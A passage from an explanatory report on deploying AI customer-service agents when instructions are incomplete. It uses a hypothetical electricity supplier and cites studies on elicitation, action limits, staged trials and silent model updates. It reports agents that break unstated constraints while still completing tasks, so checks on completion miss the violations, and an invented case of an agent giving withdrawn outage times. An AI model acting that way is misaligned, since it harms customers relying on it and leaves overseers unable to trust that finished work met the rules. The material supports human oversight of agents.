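| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The last row partly reflects the design of the test, because agents cannot be expected to follow rules they have not been told, and the researchers gave them tools whose use would break those rules. In ordinary use, agents would probably break unstated constraints much less often. But the agents finished as many tasks when they were not told the constraints as when they were, so a deployer who checked only whether the work got done would not notice the violations.

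A missing goal tends to stop the work and sometimes leads the agent to ask a question. Huang and colleagues estimated that fully answering the agents' questions would have raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when constraints were missing, because agents rarely asked about constraints.

Models also rarely flag incomplete requests. In *RPCBench* (2026), a test of product recommendation systems, they detected missing or ambiguous requirements in 10% of cases, compared with 63% to 77% for other kinds of flawed request.

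#### Consistent and inconsistent guesses

A model can give the same answer every time even when its instructions are unclear, so a deployer cannot reliably find the gaps by repeating a question. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) tested this with three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, on programming problems. One problem was to find the largest value in a list that mixed whole numbers, decimals and text. The models repeatedly returned the largest number of any kind, but the problem's author had wanted the largest whole number.

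The models settled on one wrong interpretation in about 3% to 32% of the original problems, depending on the collection. Some of these problems were probably just difficult, but difficulty alone would not explain why the rate in one collection rose from about 10% to over 50% when the descriptions were deliberately unclear.

Other tests find more variation. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) cites a measurement on ambiguous programming tasks in which two programs by the same model behaved differently on 28% of inputs, and two by different models on 57%. Both findings can be true, because a model may vary on one gap and repeat the same guess on another. If the supplier sends "Forget the refund" to its agent 20 times and gets 20 cancellations, it learns what this model does, but not whether cancelling is right or what the next model will do.

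### Will better models fill the gaps?

Underspecification may matter less as models improve. Employers never write complete job descriptions, and capable employees manage well without them. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the reasoning model o3-mini met about a fifth more unstated requirements than Llama 3.3. Some gaps are harmless. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* found gaps in both an airline's policy and a retailer's, but only the airline's lowered agents' scores. Less detail can also help. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) analyses 54 instances in which Claude Sonnet 4 failed a programming problem but solved it after the description became less specific. These instances were selected because the change worked, so they don't show that vagueness helps on average.

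The newer tests are less encouraging. The two GPT-5.6 models in *AM-Bench* did best with complete instructions but came fourth and fifth out of five, on average, when something was vague or missing. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which tested agents that research a question and write a report, found that higher-scoring agents generally lost more points when users left details out. Those agents had more points to lose, so this doesn't prove that they guessed worse, but their greater ability did not prevent the loss. Vague questions led to reports that covered less of what the user needed, though the test found no sign of more false citations.

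*PolicyBank* (2026) examined customer-service tasks that four strong models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, consistently failed, and identified failures caused by gaps in the written policy rather than by limited ability. A more capable model might guess better what the policy should have been, but it can't recover a decision the company never made.

The benefit of better models therefore depends on who has the missing information. Most people know that extreme heat is dangerous for an 89-year-old, so a better model is quite likely to handle the first customer's message well without a rule. It may also recognise possible despair in the second, but only the supplier can decide how many merely annoyed customers its staff should call back to reach one in danger. To respond to the neighbour of the woman at number 12, the agent needs information about what the supplier is willing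 to disclose, and a better model can at most recognise that this information is missing.

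## Working with an incomplete specification

The electricity supplier has never decided what its agent may tell the neighbour of the woman at number 12. If an interviewer asked the legal officer for a disclosure policy, the officer would probably reply with a paragraph about data protection. The officer would find it easier to read the neighbour's message with two possible replies, pick the one the supplier could defend, and explain why.

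### Judging examples

Elicitation from examples is a procedure for working with an incomplete specification. It needs messages that the written requirements don't fully cover, at least two replies to each, and several people who know the work.

1. Each person accepts or rejects every reply separately and writes down the reason.
2. Someone compares the reasons and words them as requirements, with conditions.
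3. The agent answers the same messages again under the new requirements, along with some it hasn't seen.
4. The group checks whether the replies have improved and whether anything else has got worse.

The results are new requirements and a set of accepted and rejected replies for later tests.

People often need questioning before they give a useful reason. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes interviews with senior practitioners, including hospital leaders, about specific AI outputs. The interviewers ask which cues led to a judgement and what would have changed it, then compare experts so that no single person's views become the standard. The supplier's interviewer might ask whether it matters that the whole street has lost power. It does, because anyone can see that on a public map. To remove most of the conflict between privacy and safety, the requirement could then be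 that the agent must hand over, may confirm a power cut in the street, and must not reveal whether an address has medical equipment on record.

*PolicyPad* (Feng, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) tested a related method with 22 experts in mental health and law, in eight small groups. Participants read example conversations with a chatbot and edited replies they disliked. A language model then suggested a rule that would have produced the edited reply. For comparison, each group also wrote rules in a simpler editor with the same chatbot but no built-in way to share and edit examples. Groups had 25 minutes to write in each editor.

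With the examples, 40 of about 77 rules (51.9%) contained something not found in existing policies such as OpenAI's Model Spec, compared with 10 of about 55 (18.2%) with the simpler editor. One new rule required the model to refer users to a lawyer if a conversation contained legally privileged information. However, experts from other groups rated the two sets of rules about equally important and agreed with them to about the same extent.

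The experts accepted every rule the language model suggested and rarely challenged one another. One expert said the suggestions were useful even when they weren't quite right. Accepting rough suggestions is fine for a first draft, but a supplier could end up with safety requirements that nobody had thought through. Staff should write their own reasons before they see any suggested wording.

Step 3 is easy to skip. In 19 earlier workshops that Feng and colleagues observed, nine mental-health experts wrote rules for OpenAI without a model that followed those rules, and one pointed out that a sensible rule might have unforeseen consequences. A similar check is necessary if a language model will apply the group's criteria to thousands of conversations. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), experts compared an educational chatbot's replies with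 automated ratings and disagreed with some of the ratings.

The method's main weakness, apart from criteria drift, is that people can judge only the examples they see.

### Letting a language model ask the questions

A language model can help think of the examples. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) introduced generative active task elicitation, in which a model questions a person and then uses the transcript to predict that person's decisions. GPT-4 either invented cases for the person to judge, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open questions. The 388 participants each had five minutes with one method. The topics were which articles they would read, when stealing bread is ethical, and which email addresses a website should accept.

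Participants then judged new cases, and the researchers measured the probability the model had given each person's answer. If the model put the chance of a "yes" at 80%, it scored 0.8 for a "yes" and 0.2 for a "no". The model-led methods beat a paragraph written by the participant in six of ten comparisons, or seven of ten when the score also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions did better in every comparison, though the margin was not always statistically significant. Participants generally found the questions no more demanding than writing.

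The written paragraphs about email addresses were slightly worse than no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu". The supplier's head of customer service could easily write a rule about refunds and then approve a refund that breaks it.

Those experiments were about personal preferences. Later studies tested whether models can interview people about what a system should do. *LLMREI* (Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang, 2025) had a GPT-4o chatbot conduct 33 interviews with people, mostly computer science students, who played the manager of a salon or a chain of ski resorts. The chatbot made about as many interviewing mistakes as students trained to avoid them. *ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) replaced the people with a simulated customer that reveals its unstated requirements for a website only when asked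 a relevant question. The study tested seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 101 websites with 632 such requirements. Most of the same researchers then built an interviewer that works through a tree of topics (*From Chat to Interview*, Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026).

| Interviewer | Who answered | Requirements drawn out |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with three sentences of instructions | People playing managers | 61% fully and 13% partly |
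| The same instructions | Simulated customer | 39% |
| Best of seven models without special instructions | Simulated customer | 32% |
| Best free-form method | Simulated customer | 52% |
| GPT-5.1 without a topic tree | Simulated customer | 13% |
| GPT-5.1 with the full topic-tree method | Simulated customer | 69% |

The first two rows differ partly because the tasks and scoring differed. The people playing managers had also just read a description of what they wanted, so it was fresh in their minds and they could volunteer it. A real night-shift supervisor may be more like the simulated customer and not mention the limit of two urgent handovers unless asked.

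The topic tree alone raised GPT-5.1's result from 13% to 41%, and the rest of the improvement came from choosing the most relevant topics and skipping unwanted ones. The tree helped most with visual style, which models otherwise almost never asked about. However, it was built from descriptions of similar websites, and no such collection exists for AI agents at electricity suppliers. The supplier could build its own tree from its hazard log and the HAZOP guide words, so that the model has to ask what happens if a handover is late, partial or reversed.

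Korn and colleagues found that in model-led interviews, the chatbot's suggestions sometimes steered the conversation, and the chatbot quickly ended interviews when people seemed short of time or interest. A manager in a hurry to launch would get a very short interview. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) reports that 65% of 66 respondents said the AI kept to the subject, but 20% reported repetitive questions and 23% missed human interaction. It warns that AI summaries can omit or alter details, and advises against relying on such interviews alone for sensitive subjects.

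A person can also lead the interview with a model's help. In *AI-assisted Script Management for Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (2026), untrained interviewers with an AI-managed script covered more of their script than trained interviewers without one, but focused on fewer topics. After the interview, a model can look for requirements that the speaker implied but did not state. In *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations*, Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues (2026) link each inferred requirement to a passage in the transcript so that someone can check it. They have tried this on only 12 interviews.

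The supplier could reasonably use a model to interview its call-centre workers, whom it would probably not interview otherwise, and have each worker correct the summary. But a person, rather than a model, should talk to the daughter of the man on the ventilator.

### Limits in place of full instructions

Neither method will cover every message, so the supplier also needs limits that hold in situations nobody foresaw. For example, a cap on refunds to one household limits the loss whether the cause is theft, a software error or a misunderstanding.

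Many companies already restrict what their AI agents can do and which systems they can reach, and decide when a person must step in, according to Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026). One security executive told the newspaper that a kill switch should be the last line of defence, and that it is better to give each agent a narrow job so that a wrong decision does limited damage.

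To set limits, a deployer needs a list of everything the agent can do and the worst result of each action. The supplier's decisions might look like this (the figures are invented).

| Type of limit | Decision | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden action | The agent may not change a customer's bank details. | Customers who have changed banks have to wait for staff. |
| Spending cap | The agent may refund £200 in a conversation, £300 to a household in three months and £2,000 an hour in total. | If a billing error means that 3,000 customers are owed £30 each, refunding them takes 45 hours. |
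| Approval by a person | Staff approve refunds above £50. | At four minutes each, 600 approvals take 40 hours a month. |
| Default when unsure | The agent hands over the conversation. | Each extra 1% of conversations handed over takes staff about 17 hours a month, at five minutes each. |

Together, these drawbacks can make an agent hardly worth having. Business Standard cites a report by the IT company Infosys and HfS Research on 500 large organisations. Almost 60% said their most advanced agents did simple, rules-based tasks, and only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. Infosys sells AI services, and the figures don't show how much value was lost by restricting agents or how much harm was prevented. But about a third of the IBM developers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed named the loss of agent capability as an obstacle to reducing risk.

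Limits on actions also do not prevent omissions or bad advice. An agent that is not allowed to handle money or accounts can still tell a family to wait while a battery runs out. Human approval becomes less reliable if the approver sees hundreds of correct refunds in a row and stops reading them, so the supplier should occasionally insert an incorrect one on purpose.

The default when unsure has a different weakness, which is that it only works if the agent notices that it is unsure. Huang and colleagues found that agents rarely asked about missing constraints. It is safer for the supplier to list the subjects that the agent may handle alone and have it hand over everything else. The list can start short, with meter readings and simple billing questions, and grow as evidence comes in.

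### A trial of 500 conversations

In a staged release, a deployer starts with few conversations and close supervision, and relaxes the limits only if the results justify it. Before each stage, the deployer needs to set stopping conditions and name someone with the authority to apply them. During the stage, staff should collect counts to compare with the tolerances and record everything that surprises them.

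The supplier's first stage is a trial of 500 conversations, in which staff read every reply before the customer sees it. (This trial and its results are invented.) The next 500 conversations to arrive would take only about 18 hours, and might not include a power cut. The supplier therefore picks them at random over four weeks. It agrees on three stopping conditions:

- The agent fails to hand over a medical conversation in its next reply.
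- The agent tries to make eight refunds that customers aren't owed.
- Staff take more than ten minutes on average to release a reply.

The second condition comes from the tolerance of £5,000 a month. At £40 per wrong refund, that allows 125 in 20,000 conversations, or about three in 500. An agent at this limit would reach eight wrong refunds, and so be stopped, only about 1% of the time. An agent at twice the limit would be stopped only 29% of the time, and one at four times the limit 93%. A small trial can therefore catch a very bad agent, but passing it doesn't show that an agent is within the tolerance.

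The trial is also too small to test for rare hazards. The supplier can expect it to include two or three medical conversations, with an 8% chance of none, so it can't replace the 3,000 acceptance tests. It is much better at revealing common surprises. Something that happens in 1% of conversations has a 99% chance of appearing at least once, compared with 39% for something that happens in 0.1% of them.

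The agent triggers none of the three stopping conditions, and it hands over the three medical conversations that arise. Staff record two surprises.

In four of 31 conversations about power cuts, the agent gives a restoration time that the network operator has already withdrawn. A family might rely on that time when deciding whether to take someone to hospital. No requirement covered this, so the incident reviewers add one. The agent may give a time only if the operator has confirmed it within the last ten minutes. Otherwise, it must say that no time is known and show the emergency number. Engineers can test this by feeding the agent an old time. The reviewers also add the four conversations to the test set and the hazard to the log.

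In six of 50 refund claims, the agent asks for a photograph of the meter and the customer, who is owed about £40, gives up. As the adviser at the debt charity had predicted, none of them complains, and staff notice only because they check the accounts afterwards. At this rate, 240 customers a month would lose £9,600 in total, although with only six cases the true number of customers could be anywhere from about 90 to 520.

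The supplier decides to stop asking for photographs for claims under £50. Wrong refunds would cost £3,200 a month at the rate seen in the trial, and the risk officer expects the change to add £2,500. The board therefore raises the tolerance for wrong refunds from £5,000 to £6,000 a month. It also adds a limit of £2,000 a month on refunds that customers are owed but don't receive. In the second stage, the agent replies directly in 2,000 conversations, and staff read each one within an hour.

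### Does revision lower the standard?

The board has just raised a limit because it expected to exceed the old one. If it raised the limit every quarter, any agent would eventually pass. Managers under pressure to launch could say each increase reflected something they had learned, and they may believe it.

The usual answer is to fix tolerances before testing and change them only with a recorded reason. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes a similar approach for model updates, in which automatic checks compare each update with safety and performance standards the deployer has already defined, and block any update that fails until someone reviews it. Any new tolerance should apply only to the next test. The supplier's agent passed its trial under the old limit of £5,000, and the board changed the limit because it wanted to treat customers differently.

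This rule makes it easier to see when standards fall but can't prevent it, because a board that badly wants to launch will find a reason to record. The supplier could add some protection by letting the owner of a risk tighten a limit alone, while only the board can loosen one. Someone who hasn't seen the test results could also judge whether the reason would have been convincing before the results were known. After a year, the risk officer could count how many changes tightened a limit and how many loosened one.

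Refusing all revisions would be a mistake too, because people set the first limits when they knew least about the agent. Whether to accept a revision depends partly on who bears the extra risk. The higher refund limit costs the supplier money and leaves customers better off. The head of customer service might also propose giving staff 40 minutes, instead of 20, to open a medical conversation, because the night shift can't keep up. The board should refuse, because the families would bear that risk and their batteries last no longer than before.

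### When to ask again

Even a well-tested agent can change without the supplier doing anything. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 model endpoints, the addresses through which software uses a model, at ten providers. They sent each endpoint the letter "x" every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the possible next words or word fragments. A lasting shift in these probabilities suggests a change in the model or the equipment that runs it.

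They found 37 suspected changes at seven providers, and none at OpenAI. Nearly all involved models with downloadable weights, which users might have expected to stay the same. The method can't show whether a model got worse, and some changes may have been trivial. Two of the providers they asked about earlier suspected changes replied but would not give details, and one of them said it made changes regularly.

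*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) measured how far AI systems endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim. In October 2025, the web version of Grok 4 gave scores from 10 to 92, with an average of 33. Two weeks later, with no documented new version, its scores were between 70 and 75, while scores through the programming interface had not changed. If the supplier tested its agent only through such an interface, it could miss a change that every customer saw, so it should send its test messages through the web chat that customers use.

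A fixed model name gives little protection against changes to the model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine model providers disclose. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published a central list showing which version each general name currently referred to. One name, "deepseek-chat", covered ten releases in 19 months. DeepSeek documented those releases, so a careful customer could have known about them. But the supplier gets its model through a developer, which may not tell it about new releases.

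These researchers observed from outside, and none followed a deployer's own change process to see what it missed. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, an article by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, describes changes a utility could miss because they may not require a change request: a vendor switches on a feature in a product approved years ago, an employee connects a tool to new data, or a model update alters what an operator sees. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) warns that problems after updates can go unnoticed until users complain, and advises using fixed versions where possible and repeating tests after even minor updates.

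Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for providers. A large change in capability or refusals would require a new evaluation, a measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documentation, and a change to a component such as the instructions or tools would require disclosure. A deployer can use similar triggers to decide when to consult its respondents again.

| Change | How the supplier finds out | What it does again |
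|---|---|---|
| A new version of the model | The developer's notice, and 100 fixed messages sent through the web chat every night | Repeats the acceptance test, and has staff judge a fresh set of replies |
| A new tool, such as one that books engineers' visits | A monthly check of everything the agent can do | Applies the guide words to the new action and sets limits on it |
| A new group of users, such as customers taken over from a failed supplier | Notice from the legal officer before the transfer | Interviews some of them and checks their medical records on the accounts |
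| Fewer staff at night | Notice from the operations director before the change | Repeats the simulation with five urgent handovers |

The nightly messages would reliably detect only the first of these. The last does not change the software, so the operations director has to know that cutting a night shift also changes the AI system.
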